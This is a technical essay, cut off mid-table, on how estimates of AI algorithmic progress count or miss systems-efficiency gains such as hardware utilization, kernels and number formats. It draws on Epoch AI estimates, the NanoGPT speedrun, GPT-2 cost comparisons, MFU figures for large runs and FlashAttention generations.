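The true gain in A is 3.0 ÷ 1.5, or 2. The analyst finds 3.0 ÷ 1.0, or 3, because the inferred compute leaves out half a unit of work the chips did. The analyst therefore records a gain of 1.73× per year instead of 1.41×. An analyst with the parameter and token counts would have found the correct 2.

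In general,

recorded growth in A = true growth in A × growth in (true U ÷ assumed U)

A constant error in assumed utilization therefore does not affect the rate. If every developer achieves 40% and the analyst always assumes 30%, all the compute figures are too low by a quarter, but the trend is still correct. Only a change in the gap between assumed and actual utilization distorts A. Epoch AI borrows utilization figures from contemporary models, which should keep the gap from widening much, provided that some of those models' developers report their utilization.

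A wrong utilization assumption can also make an algorithm look less efficient than it is. If an analyst assigns a mixture-of-experts model the higher utilization typical of a dense model, the inferred compute is too high. Wrong assumptions about number format can also distort the estimate. If a developer trains in FP8 and the analyst assumes 16-bit peak speed with a typical 16-bit utilization, the extra speed is counted as algorithmic efficiency, A.

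Few models have their own utilization data. When Epoch AI broke down the growth of training compute, it had utilization estimates for only 22 models, which showed a slight upward trend. It left utilization out of the main breakdown because the data were poor and the effect was small. It is unclear how many entries in the database were calculated from chip time rather than from parameters and tokens, and that share determines how much utilization gains can affect estimates of algorithmic progress.

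We can still estimate an upper limit on the error by supposing that true utilization doubled over five years while the assumed utilization stayed the same. If every compute figure were calculated from chip time, the recorded annual rate of progress would be too high by a factor of 1.15, so a true rate of 3× a year would appear as 3.4×. If only half of the figures were calculated this way, spread evenly over the years, the rate would be too high by a factor of about 1.07.

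Comparisons between individual models can be off by much more, because annualizing a change over a short interval magnifies any error. Epoch AI mentions that OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over a year, that fivefold difference becomes 5¹², or more than 200 million. A 1.5× error in one model's assumed utilization would likewise appear as a spurious gain of 130× a year. Epoch AI dismisses such cases as outliers and relies on medians.

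### Prices and training costs

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated how fast the cost to users of reaching a given benchmark score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. They calculated each model's cost by multiplying the tokens it used on the benchmark by the lowest price available at the time. Their main estimate of algorithmic progress uses GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and only open-weight models. Any company can host these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the hardware. Among the open-weight models with the best score for the money, the cost of a given score fell 4.6× a year. After dividing by the fall in hardware prices, they estimated algorithmic progress at 3.2× a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5× to 6.8×.

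Gundlach and colleagues describe this remainder as algorithmic progress, in the sense of fewer operations for a given task, but they don't observe the number of operations. The remainder includes everything that lowers the price of an answer except cheaper hardware, including faster kernels, larger batches, smaller key-value caches and lower profit margins. It also includes lower-precision formats, unless the hardware trend already counts their higher peak speeds. In the terms used here, the remainder is growth in A × U for serving models, plus any change in margins. It excludes utilization during training, because a company that hosts an open-weight model doesn't pay to train it.

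The hardware adjustment may be slightly too large. Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware costs fall by 30% a year, so they divide by 1.43. According to the title of the Epoch AI analysis they cite, performance per dollar improves by around 30% a year, which would mean dividing by 1.30 and getting a remainder of 3.5× instead of 3.2×. The choice of models affects the remainder far more. For all open-weight models, not just the best value at each date, the cost of a given score on the same benchmark fell only 1.2× a year. Hardware prices fell faster than that, so the remainder is 0.85×, which taken literally would mean that algorithms became slightly less efficient.

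Company statements can be broader still. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei describes "compute multipliers". A multiplier of 2 lets a developer reach a given result for $5 million instead of $10 million. Multipliers can come from changing the model's architecture or from running the model more efficiently on its hardware, and Amodei adds that new generations of hardware have the same effect. Most multipliers are around 1.2×, some are about 2×, and a few are about 10×.

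Amodei guesses that the total is now about 4× a year, compared with the 1.68× a year that Amodei's team at OpenAI published in 2020, which matches Hernandez and Brown's doubling time of 16 months. Amodei notes that the 1.68× figure leaves out efficiency and hardware, which suggests that the 4× includes both. The essay also uses the 4× to judge whether the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model for unusually little money, which supports this reading. If so, the 4× combines growth in A × U with growth in hardware performance per dollar. Dividing out hardware gains of 1.3× to 1.43× a year leaves about 2.8× to 3.1× for A × U. This result depends on Amodei's guess, but it shows that the 4× need not conflict with a lower operation-based rate.

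*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay by Steven Byrnes revised in February 2026, lists three of these rates as halving times: 8 months from Epoch AI, 6 months from Amodei and 7½ months from *The Price of Progress*. These rates measure different quantities. Epoch AI's is A in training, Amodei's probably includes U and better hardware, and the one from *The Price of Progress* is A × U in serving.

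By early 2024, Epoch AI offered an interactive model of AI progress that counted algorithmic progress and hardware efficiency separately. At the standard settings, algorithms for language models improved by roughly 2.3× a year. Hardware efficiency, which covered parallelization, number formats and similar optimizations, improved by an average of about 1.35× a year, though this figure was a model setting rather than a measurement. Over four years, these settings imply that the same result takes 28 times fewer operations and, with both gains combined, 93 times less hardware-time.

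Later work has tended to merge the terms again. To estimate how fast the efficiency of running AI models improves, Tadepalli pools four estimates: *The Price of Progress*, Ho and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu, and the part of *On the Origin* that doesn't depend on scale. The first includes kernel and utilization gains in serving, while the other three estimate training efficiency and are designed to exclude such gains, so the pooled figure of about 2.5× a year measures neither A nor A × U. Tadepalli's purpose calls for A × U, because faster serving lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so the training estimates omit gains that matter here.

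The table compares the estimates. Contests that record training time on fixed chips, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, would belong with the estimates that include U.

| Estimate | What it measures | Rate per year | Are kernel and utilization gains inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | FLOP to match AlexNet | 1.7× | No |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Compute for a fixed image-classification accuracy | 2.5× | Not by design |
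| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss, given parameters and tokens | 2.7× | No |
| Gundlach and colleagues, *On the Origin* | FLOP to a fixed loss, in experiments | 2.1× at 2023 scale | No, apart from the effect of scale |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues; Scher; Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Benchmark results, given estimated training compute | 3–20× | Not by design, but may leak in |
| Epoch AI's interactive model | Separate terms for algorithms and hardware efficiency | 2.3× and 1.35× | Yes, in the second term |
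| Gundlach and colleagues, *The Price of Progress* | Price of a fixed score, adjusted for hardware | 3.2× | Yes, for serving |
| Amodei | Cost of training to a fixed capability | About 4× | Yes, probably with hardware gains |

### Uncertainty in the rates themselves

Whether the estimates include utilization gains matters less than it might seem, because the estimated rates of algorithmic progress are so uncertain. The error bars across the estimates in Epoch AI's review run from about 1.1× to 300× a year.

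Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, identified a bias in Ho and colleagues' method. Ho and colleagues assume that every laboratory has the same algorithms in a given year. But some laboratories have better algorithms than others, and a laboratory probably decides how much data and compute to use after it has seen how well its algorithms work. If laboratories with excellent algorithms can release leading models without much data, the unmeasured quality of their algorithms is correlated with small datasets. The fit then attributes too little of the improvement to data and too much to the passage of time, which is how it measures algorithmic progress. If the laboratories with the best algorithms also use the most data, the method underestimates algorithmic progress instead.

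Whitfill simulated both cases using the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data and a true growth rate of 45% a year. The estimated growth rate was 93% when the correlation between hidden quality and dataset size was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5. The exact figures depend on how much laboratories differ, which nobody knows.

There is some evidence for overestimation. In controlled experiments, where the algorithm stays fixed, the exponent that links loss to the amount of data is about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The estimated growth rate is a ratio with this exponent in the denominator, so Whitfill concludes, as a first pass, that the rate is about nine times too high. Applying that correction to the whole 2.7× a year would leave only 1.12×. Whitfill warns that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute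 the difference to the scale of the models in their data. The ninefold correction is better read as a sign of how large the method's error could be than as a new estimate.

Utilization may contribute to this bias, even though U does not appear in the equation. A laboratory with good systems engineers gets more training out of its chips, so it can use more data. If it also tends to have better algorithms, hidden algorithmic quality and dataset size rise together, and the fit understates algorithmic progress.

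Growth rates multiply, so logarithms are the right scale for comparing these effects. The hardware-efficiency term in Epoch AI's old model, 1.35× a year, is 0.30 in natural logarithms. The 80% interval in Epoch AI's review, from 2× to 50×, is 3.2 wide, so including or excluding systems efficiency shifts the estimate by about a tenth of that width. Utilization gains that enter the estimates through assumed utilization have a smaller effect, at most 0.14 a year even if utilization doubled in five years. The accounting is therefore a secondary concern for anyone who wants to know whether software progress is 3× or 10× a year.

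Systems efficiency becomes important if the true rate of algorithmic progress is near the bottom of the range. If the rate is 3× a year, or 1.10 in natural logarithms, a systems gain of 1.35× (0.30) adds a little over a quarter. But the scale-independent gains in *On the Origin* are only 0.09 a year, and Whitfill's ninefold correction would reduce Ho and colleagues' estimate to 0.11. If either figure is close to the rate at which algorithms improve at a fixed scale, and 1.35× is roughly right for systems efficiency, then kernels, parallelization and number formats have contributed about three times as much as better algorithms to what a developer can do with the same chips.

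## How large are the gains that operation counts leave out?

Epoch AI's figure of 1.35× a year for hardware efficiency was a default setting in a model. Measuring such gains directly requires a task scored by running time, in which people change the code but the goal and the chips stay fixed. The NanoGPT speedrun comes closest. Contestants use eight H100s to train a small language model on FineWeb, a public dataset, and the record goes to the program that reaches a loss of 3.28 on held-out text in the least time. The starting point in May 2024 was a 45-minute run of llm.c, Karpathy's program for reproducing the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters). By March 2026 the record was 1.43 minutes, about 31 times faster.

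The chips and the dataset stay the same, so the 31× comes entirely from needing fewer operations and performing them faster.

### How the 31× divides

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, used an AI model to help classify all 77 records up to March 2026 by how novel the idea was and where it came from. Shallow and moderate ideas account for about 21× of the 31×. Ideas imported from papers or software libraries contributed 6.7×, adapted ideas 3.0×, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6×. Early records mostly changed the model's architecture, while later ones more often changed kernels and optimizers (the rules for updating a model's parameters).

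None of these labels shows whether a speedup came from doing fewer operations or from doing them faster. In Record 12, for example, the program switched to FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool for attention patterns, and ran 30% faster. Such a tool can skip parts of the score matrix and also compute the rest faster.

*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) separates FLOP reductions from other gains. Gundlach had two AI tools, Claude and Codex, estimate the training tokens and FLOP behind each record, then compared the fall in FLOP with the fall in time. Gains other than FLOP reductions came to only about 1.1× over the whole contest, leaving about 28× for FLOP reductions.

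In the first eight months, contestants cut training time 14× and training data 13.7×, from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion. These figures also suggest that faster execution contributed almost nothing to the speedup, unless the work per token rose a lot.

The llm.c baseline had limited room for such gains. Training 124 million parameters on 10 billion tokens takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Eight H100s at their BF16 peak could do 2.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in the 45 minutes the baseline took, so its utilization was about 35%. At the practical ceiling of 80–85%, it could have become at most 2.4 times faster in that format. Few people would have started with utilization that high. In *scaling gpt2*, Schwartz added known speedups one at a time to a program for the same model and ended at 3 million tokens per second on eight H100s, below the llm.c baseline's average of 3.7 million.

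llm.c had even higher utilization on older chips. Willison (2024) reports that it took 90 minutes on eight A100s, which works out to 55% utilization. The H100 has 3.2 times the A100's peak throughput but only halved the time, so utilization fell. Engineers who move an efficient program to a new chip therefore often have to regain the utilization they had on the old one.

### Net and gross gains

The 1.1× is a net figure, and the contestants did more systems work than it suggests. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the early records with their times, and three of the first ten look like systems changes:

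- spreading the overhead of the Muon optimizer across the chips (15.2 to 13.1 minutes);
- upgrading to a newer version of PyTorch (13.1 to 12.0 minutes);
- storing intermediate results in BF16 (8.2 to 7.8 minutes).

Together these made training 1.33 times faster. Systems work continued after that, for example in record 60, which according to METR merged steps of the loss calculation into a single kernel.

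If systems changes alone gave well over 1.1×, other changes must have lowered utilization. Muon is a likely example. It was one of the contest's most successful ideas because it reduces the training a model needs, but it adds work to each step, and a later record partly reduced that overhead. An analyst who adds up the gains from the systems records will therefore find a larger gain than one who compares utilization at the start and the end. The start-to-end figure belongs in E = A × U × H, because the sum of the systems gains leaves out the effect of the algorithmic changes on U.

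The 1.1× is also rough because AI tools estimated the FLOP from logs. In the contest's second track, which uses a model with 350 million parameters, Gundlach found a larger gap between FLOP and time. That comparison starts from a later record because the first lacks the necessary data.

### What a further 1% costs

By 2026, most records saved a second or two. Running times differ between machines by about as much. One contributor reran the 86.10-second record on their own machine and got 86.74 seconds, then improved that to 86.22. The maintainer checks the difference between the old and new versions on the same hardware and subtracts it from the official time, which lets such small gains be counted.

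METR (2026) estimated how much human work these gains take. Two leading contributors recalled spending about 142 hours on six records that together saved 9.8%. METR used an AI model to estimate the effort behind the other records, then scaled those estimates up to match the contributors' recollections. By this estimate, each 1% saved took about 16 hours, or $2,500 at $150 an hour. That cost stayed about the same while the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. METR calls this stability surprising and doubts that it would hold over a wider range. The estimate leaves out most of the research that contributors borrowed from papers.

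AI systems have set several records, often through systems work. *Aster* (2026) describes one set by the AI research agent of the same name, which cut the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds purely by refining kernels. The same paper credits two earlier AI systems with gains of 0.9% and 1.3%. METR then ran general-purpose models on the task for up to $10,000 each. The two best, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, gained about 1.5% and 1%, mostly by needing fewer training steps or less attention. The clearest systems gain was about 0.4%, from GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds data to the chips. METR concluded that a human would have matched the two models' total gains for $3,300 and $2,300, respectively. Specialized systems have achieved larger gains. Wang (2026) reported in June that one from the company Recursive had cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, or 3%.

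### Counting from 2019

METR also cites Parker Whitfill's estimate that training a model as good as the original GPT-2 became 707 times faster on fixed hardware between 2019 and 2026. METR puts FLOP efficiency growth at 1.6–1.7× a year, which compounds to 27–41× over seven years. Dividing 707 by that range leaves a gain of 17–26× from faster execution, compared with Gundlach's 1.1×.

Most of this disagreement probably comes from the baseline. llm.c combined a model design from 2019 with systems code from 2024. Its kernels already included FlashAttention and other optimizations, so the speedrun doesn't measure the progress made on those before May 2024. But its algorithm was still close to GPT-2's, and the early records mostly brought it up to date. The speedrun therefore captures about seven years of progress in A and less than two years of progress in U. Gundlach likewise spreads the 28×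 FLOP gain over seven years, which gives 1.61× a year.

A factor near 20 is too large for better kernels alone, unless the old code used less than 5% of the chip's peak. METR mentions BF16 among the gains in Whitfill's total, and changing the number format can give a large speedup on fixed hardware. An A100 peaks at 19.5 trillion FLOP/s in standard 32-bit arithmetic and at 312 trillion in 16-bit formats, a factor of 16. But that factor applies to old 32-bit code run on a modern GPU. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on Google's TPU v3, which already multiplied matrices in BF16, so OpenAI was not losing a factor of 16 in 2019.

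Better data may also explain part of the gap, because the 17–26× is a remainder that includes whatever the FLOP rate leaves out. Gundlach's 1.61× excludes better data. Including it would raise the FLOP gain for the smallest GPT-2 from about 30× to about 300×. If Whitfill's total includes better data and the 1.6–1.7× does not, faster execution would account for only about 2×.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes guesses that optimization for a given setup might be worth 20× over an early, careless implementation, and perhaps 3× once engineers have made the easy improvements. A reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, puts the gain nearer 2×, on the grounds that the hardware utilization of large training runs has barely changed since 2019. These estimates can both be right, because old code on a new chip can run 20 times slower than code optimized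 for that chip, even if each generation of code used its own chips about equally well.

METR describes what is evidently the same estimate in two different ways. Its first note on the speedrun describes Whitfill's 707× as a gain in wall-clock time, which makes it growth in A × U. Its July note describes a fall of around 700× in the compute required, which would be growth in A alone. Taken literally, the July wording would put algorithmic progress at 2.6× a year instead of 1.6–1.7×.

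### GPT-2's training bill

Costs offer another way to measure the systems gains made before 2024. OpenAI's largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, cost an estimated $43,000–50,000 to train in 2019. Karpathy reproduced it for $672 in 2024. (METR sets a "~75×" from Gundlach beside Whitfill's 707×. It matches $50,000 ÷ $672, so it includes cheaper hardware and stops before the speedrun.)

Gundlach divides the fall in cost by the improvement in hardware per dollar and by the saving in FLOP, and attributes the rest to utilization and similar gains:

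$50,000 ÷ 10 ÷ 3 ÷ $672 = 2.5

The factor of 3 is the saving in FLOP, mainly from training on fewer tokens. Gundlach divides by 11 instead of the rounded 10 and reports the result as 2.25×. The 11 is the ratio of FLOP per dollar on an H100 (1,979 trillion FLOP/s for $3.44 an hour) to FLOP per dollar on a TPU v3 device (420 trillion FLOP/s for $8 an hour).

That H100 figure is the chip's peak in FP8, or in 16-bit formats with the special pattern of zeros, but llm.c trains in BF16 with ordinary matrices, for which the peak is 989 trillion operations per second. The TPU's 420 trillion is an ordinary BF16 figure. If we use the ordinary BF16 peak for both chips, hardware performance per dollar improved only 5.5×, and the remainder doubles.

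| H100 peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Hardware gain per dollar | Remainder if GPT-2 cost $43,000 | Remainder if GPT-2 cost $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,979 | 11× | 1.9× | 2.3× |
| 1,979, rounded as in the formula | 10× | 2.1× | 2.5× |
| 989 | 5.5× | 3.9× | 4.5× |

Each training run is the same across the rows. A factor of two counts as NVIDIA's contribution under the higher peak and as a software gain under the lower one.

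Utilization is one way to check which row is right. Gundlach assumes that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about 100 billion tokens, or 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At $8 an hour, $43,000 bought enough TPU time for 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, so OpenAI's utilization was about 11%. Karpathy's $672 bought 195 hours on an H100. If his run used a third as many FLOP as OpenAI's, its utilization was 43% of the BF16 peak, or 22% of the higher peak. The 43% figure is believable, because the same program reached 35% of the BF16 peak on the smallest GPT-2, and the larger matrices in a bigger model usually raise utilization.

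The weakest input is the number of times OpenAI went through its dataset. Gundlach assumes ten passes. Other sources give 12, 20 or 100, and Gundlach rejects 20 because it would leave a remainder below 1, which would mean that software had become less efficient. But that result depends on the assumed peak throughput. At the correct peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, 20 passes leave a remainder of about 2, which is possible. The remainder could therefore be anywhere from about 2× to 4.5×, and Gundlach warns that the prices and pass counts could be off by a factor of four.

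If the remainder was 3.9–4.5×, systems efficiency grew by 1.31–1.35× a year from 2019 to 2024, almost exactly the rate set in Epoch AI's model. Gundlach's 1.1× for the speedrun is about 1.05× a year. Growth should slow like this as utilization approaches its ceiling, but the two figures come from models of different sizes.

Multiplying the gains from the two periods gives a rough total systems gain since 2019 of between 2.1×, using the published peak, and 5×, using the matching peak. The FLOP gain over the same seven years is 28×, excluding data. On a log scale, operation counts therefore leave out between a fifth and a third of the combined progress.

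### nanochat and GPT-3

Karpathy's newer program, nanochat, extends the cost comparison to 2026. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and that training a slightly better model in January 2026 took 3.04 hours on eight H100s and cost about $73. The cost fell about 600×, or 2.5× a year. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy credits better hardware, software, algorithms and data, but does not estimate how much each contributed.

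Byrnes does divide it, as a plausibility check:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (optimizations) × 8 (better data) = 600

Karpathy's figures support the first factor. They imply a price of $3 per H100-hour, which at the BF16 peak gives 6.3 times as much computing per dollar as the TPUs offered. The hardware-time needed has therefore fallen about 94×, which is the growth in A × U.

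The other three factors are guesses, but the estimate of 11% utilization for GPT-2 limits them. Byrnes's 2.5× for optimizations would put nanochat's utilization at 28%. If nanochat's utilization was 40%, optimizations contributed 3.6× and the operation count fell by a factor of 26. Even at 85% utilization, the operation count must have fallen by a factor of at least 12. These estimates don't show how much of that reduction came from better algorithms and how much from better data. Byrnes put the contribution of better data at 8× because GPT-2 learned from pages linked on Reddit and nanochat from selected educational texts.

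For larger models, the only estimate comes from a thought experiment. An essay from early 2024 estimated what OpenAI would need to retrain GPT-3, its 2020 model with 175 billion parameters. OpenAI trained the original on 10,000 V100 chips for 14.8 days at 19.6% utilization. The essay's median estimate is that reaching the same quality would take 170 times fewer FLOP and 414 times less hardware-time, so an equally powerful cluster could finish in under an hour. Dividing 414 by 170 gives the gain from utilization and number formats, which is about 2.4×, or 1.25× a year.

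The essay's author multiplied samples from probability distributions for six factors. The hardware efficiency factor has a median of 2.5× and an 80% interval of 1.7–3.3×. The median would raise GPT-3's utilization to 49%. This factor is among the better supported because other large training runs had already exceeded 40% utilization. The largest factor, 3.5×, represents improvements that OpenAI had supposedly made but not published. This makes the total uncertain too, and the author gave a 27% chance that it exceeded 1,000×.

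The table puts the estimates together. "Faster execution" covers utilization and number formats, and none of the figures include cheaper hardware.

| Comparison | Period | Fewer operations | Faster execution | Measured | Estimated or guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun (Gundlach) | 2024–2026 | 28× | 1.1× | Training times | FLOP, by AI tools |
| GPT-2's bill (Gundlach, with either peak) | 2019–2024 | 3× | 1.9–4.5× | Karpathy's cost | GPT-2's cost and tokens |
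| GPT-2 on fixed hardware (Whitfill) | 2019–2026 | 27–41× | 17–26×, possibly including data | Speedrun times | The rest |
| nanochat (Byrnes) | 2019–2026 | 40× | 2.5× | nanochat's cost and time | The whole split |
| GPT-3 retraining | 2020–2024 | 170× | 2.4× | GPT-3's chip time and FLOP | Everything after 2020 |

Apart from Whitfill's, the estimates of the gain from faster execution that start in 2019 or 2020 range from about 2× to 5×. They aren't fully independent, because three of them use the same cost figure for GPT-2 or the same speedrun, and several rely on the fact that utilization can't rise much further.

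### From eight chips to a frontier run

The speedrun's baseline took 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and Reflection's Beam model took about 3.3 × 10²⁴, nearly half a million times as much. Some of the contest's algorithms have worked after a similar increase in scale, most clearly Muon, which the developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted. Gundlach also found that contestants' improvements produced similar, though slightly smaller, gains on a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, expects that some of the tricks won't work at larger scales.

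The systems results carry over less well to large runs. All eight chips sit in one machine, so contestants don't have to send data across a network of thousands of chips or recover from a crash partway through weeks of training. The contest also rewards savings that would be negligible in a large run. In a run of 77 seconds, loading data and warming up kernels take a noticeable share of the time, and Gundlach recommends tracking FLOP and data instead of time as the records get shorter. One of the speedrun's newer tracks already avoids this problem. The model, data and architecture are all fixed, according to Prime Intellect, a company that set AI agents to work on the track. Contestants compete on the number of training steps, so a faster kernel doesn't help.

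A speedrun also can't measure the benefit of systems work that mainly makes larger models possible. Gundlach argues that much of the investment in FlashAttention and parallelization is of this kind. Without that work, a developer could not train the larger model at any reasonable cost, so there is no earlier training time to compare with.

Byrnes adds that engineers have to keep working just to hold utilization steady as chips get faster and clusters grow. A small example is llm.c, whose utilization dropped from 55% on A100s to 35% on H100s. Systems engineers at a frontier laboratory could double a program's speed on each new cluster and still report the same utilization every year.

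## How can systems work be counted twice, or not at all?

The reported utilization of large training runs roughly doubled between 2020 and 2022 and has not clearly risen since, although systems engineers kept finding ways to improve it throughout. As in the NanoGPT speedrun, adding up the individual improvements therefore gives a larger figure than comparing utilization over time. Both figures have uses, but multiplying compute growth by the wrong one either counts the same work twice or leaves it out.

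### Utilization from GPT-3 to 2026

Google's *Benchmarking FLOPs utilization on TPU v4* gives an MFU of 21% for GPT-3, close to the 19.6% in the retraining estimate. It gives 46% for PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model of 2022, but PaLM runs some layers in parallel, so Google warns against comparing PaLM's figure directly with the others. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 38–43% for Meta's largest model of 2024.

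Meta reported a speed of 390 trillion FLOP/s per GPU in FP8 for Llama 4 Behemoth, a 2025 mixture-of-experts model, rather than a percentage of peak. If the GPUs were H100s, that speed is 39% of the BF16 peak or 20% of the FP8 peak.

| Model | Year | Chips | MFU | Peak used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 10,000 V100 | 21% | 16-bit |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 2021 | 4,096 TPU v3 | 32% | 16-bit |
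| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and NVIDIA) | 2021 | 2,240 A100 | 30% | 16-bit |
| PaLM | 2022 | 6,144 TPU v4 | 46% | 16-bit |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | Up to 16,384 H100 | 38–43% | 16-bit |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 2025 | 32,000 GPUs | 39% or 20% | 16-bit or 8-bit |
| Pangu Ultra MoE (Huawei) | 2025 | About 6,000 Ascend | 30% | 16-bit |
| Beam | 2026 | 6,144 B300 | 21% | 16-bit |

Most of the large runs since PaLM have stayed near or below 40% of peak 16-bit throughput. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a higher figure, 55% on about 12,000 GPUs, for MegaScale, a 2024 system. Pangu and Beam are mixture-of-experts models, which are harder to run efficiently, so their low figures don't show that engineering got worse.

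Llama 4's utilization was about half of Llama 3's when measured against the peak of the number format Meta used. Benchmarks of DeepSeek-V3, another mixture-of-experts model, give similar levels. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 368 trillion FLOP/s per GPU on H100s in FP8, 1,048 trillion on GB200s and 1,233 trillion on GB300s. A reasonable 8-bit peak for the GB200 and GB300, which are Blackwell systems, is 5,000 trillion FLOP/s. Utilization is then 19% on the H100s, 21% on the GB200s and 25% on the GB300s, so a new chip doesn't always lower utilization once engineers have tuned the software for it.

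Few MFU figures are public, and developers choose which to publish. The Information, citing a person who had seen an internal memo, reported an MFU of around 11% at xAI, which has about 500,000 NVIDIA GPUs. Definitions of MFU also differ. *Beam Model Technical Report* shows MFU falling to 13.7% in a later training phase with texts of up to 32,000 tokens, and to 7.7% at 512,000. Part of that fall may occur because Reflection's formula omits the arithmetic inside attention, which was only about 2% of the total in pretraining but whose share grows with the length of the texts.

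### Why heavy engineering can leave utilization flat

Meta (2026), which describes training an advertising model, splits MFU into two factors. Local MFU is the MFU of single layers on one GPU. The scaling ratio is the share of local MFU that remains when thousands of GPUs work together. New chips tend to lower local MFU, and larger clusters tend to lower the scaling ratio.

Local MFU falls when a chip's arithmetic speeds up more than its memory. An A100 has a 16-bit peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s and loads up to 2 trillion bytes per second from main memory, so it needs about 156 operations per byte to stay busy. An H100 needs about 300. A kernel that performs 200 operations per byte could keep an A100 busy, but it would reach at most two-thirds of an H100's peak. From the H100 to the B200, main memory speed roughly kept pace with arithmetic, and the bottleneck moved to other parts of the chip.

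Clusters have grown from 10,000 chips for GPT-3 to 200,000 for xAI's Grok 4, according to Epoch AI. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the overhead of exchanging parameters and gradients at 10–15% with only 64 GPUs. Splitting a model's layers into four successive stages adds another 15–25%, because some chips have to wait for others at the start and end of each batch.

Llama 3's MFU fell from 43% on about 8,000 GPUs to 41% on about 16,000, because Meta kept the total batch the same and each group of GPUs had fewer texts to process. Doubling the GPUs therefore gave 1.91 times the compute per second, rather than twice as much. Keeping the drop in MFU that small took careful tuning of the parallelization, hardware and software.

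Larger clusters also fail more often. Reflection's pretraining run recovered from 103 interruptions in 21.9 days, and a typical restart took about an hour, including the time to return to full speed. For the last fifth of the training steps, Reflection relaunched the run with fixes such as better detection of faulty hardware and a different checkpoint schedule. The share of time spent on steps that counted rose from 73.2% to 92.3%. The steady-state MFU of 21% does not include this 1.26× gain.

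### Three generations of FlashAttention

FlashAttention's developers reported what share of peak speed it reached on each generation of chips, and their results show how much work it can take to keep utilization from falling. Dao found in *FlashAttention-2* that the original kernel reached only 25–40% of an A100's peak, compared with 80–90% for good matrix multiplication kernels. The new kernel roughly doubled the speed by spreading long texts over more of the chip's processors and by doing less arithmetic other than matrix multiplication. Each of those other operations takes an A100 16 times as long as one in a matrix multiplication.

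Hazy Research's 2023 blog post *FlashAttention-2* reports that the same code ran at up to 335 trillion FLOP/s on the H100, compared with 230 trillion on the A100. Attention sped up only 1.5×, although the H100's peak speed is 3.2× the A100's.

*FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) rewrote the kernel for the H100. Softmax needs exponentials, and the H100 can calculate only 3.9 trillion of them per second. In a typical case they take half as long as the matrix multiplications. In the new kernel, one group of threads works on softmax while another multiplies matrices, and then the two groups swap. In one test this scheduling raised the speed from 570 trillion to 620–640 trillion FLOP/s.

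On the B200, each processor multiplies matrices twice as fast per clock cycle as on the H100, but it calculates exponentials and reads its nearby memory no faster. For a typical block of attention scores, the exponentials now take as long as the multiplications. In *FlashAttention-4*, Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues therefore approximate some exponentials with polynomials, which other arithmetic units can evaluate. They could not reuse the previous version, because Blackwell chips such as the B200 don't run its matrix instructions. NVIDIA has since doubled the rate of exponentials on the B300, so the best design may change again.

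| Kernel | Chip | Best speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | A100 | 124 | 25–40% |
| FlashAttention-2 | A100 | 230 | 50–73% |
| FlashAttention-2, unchanged | H100 | 335 | About 35% |
| FlashAttention-3 | H100 | 740 | 75% |
| FlashAttention-4 | B200 | 1,613 | 71% |

From FlashAttention-2 on the A100 to FlashAttention-4 on the B200, attention became seven times as fast, and the best share of peak hardly moved.

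When the H100 replaced the A100, attention became 3.2 times as fast. Running the old kernel, FlashAttention-2, on the new chip accounts for 1.46× of this, and the new kernel, FlashAttention-3, for the other 2.2×. (These are best figures from somewhat different tests. In matched tests of the forward pass, FlashAttention-3 was 1.5–2.0 times as fast as FlashAttention-2.) Peak chip speed also rose 3.2×. An analyst who counts that full rise as hardware progress, and then multiplies by 2.2 for the kernel, gets 7× and has counted the kernel twice. Attention speed kept up with peak speed only because software used the new chip as well as it had used the old one, and that took the new kernel.

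### Restoring utilization on a larger cluster

Byrnes describes the same problem for a whole training run. A developer has 60% utilization and buys more chips. The larger network causes delays, and utilization drops to 40%. Engineers then bring it back to 60%. Byrnes doesn't say how many chips the developer buys, so the table assumes that the number doubles.

| | Old cluster | New cluster before the repair | New cluster after the repair |
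|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware-time H | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Utilization U | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Performed compute C | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

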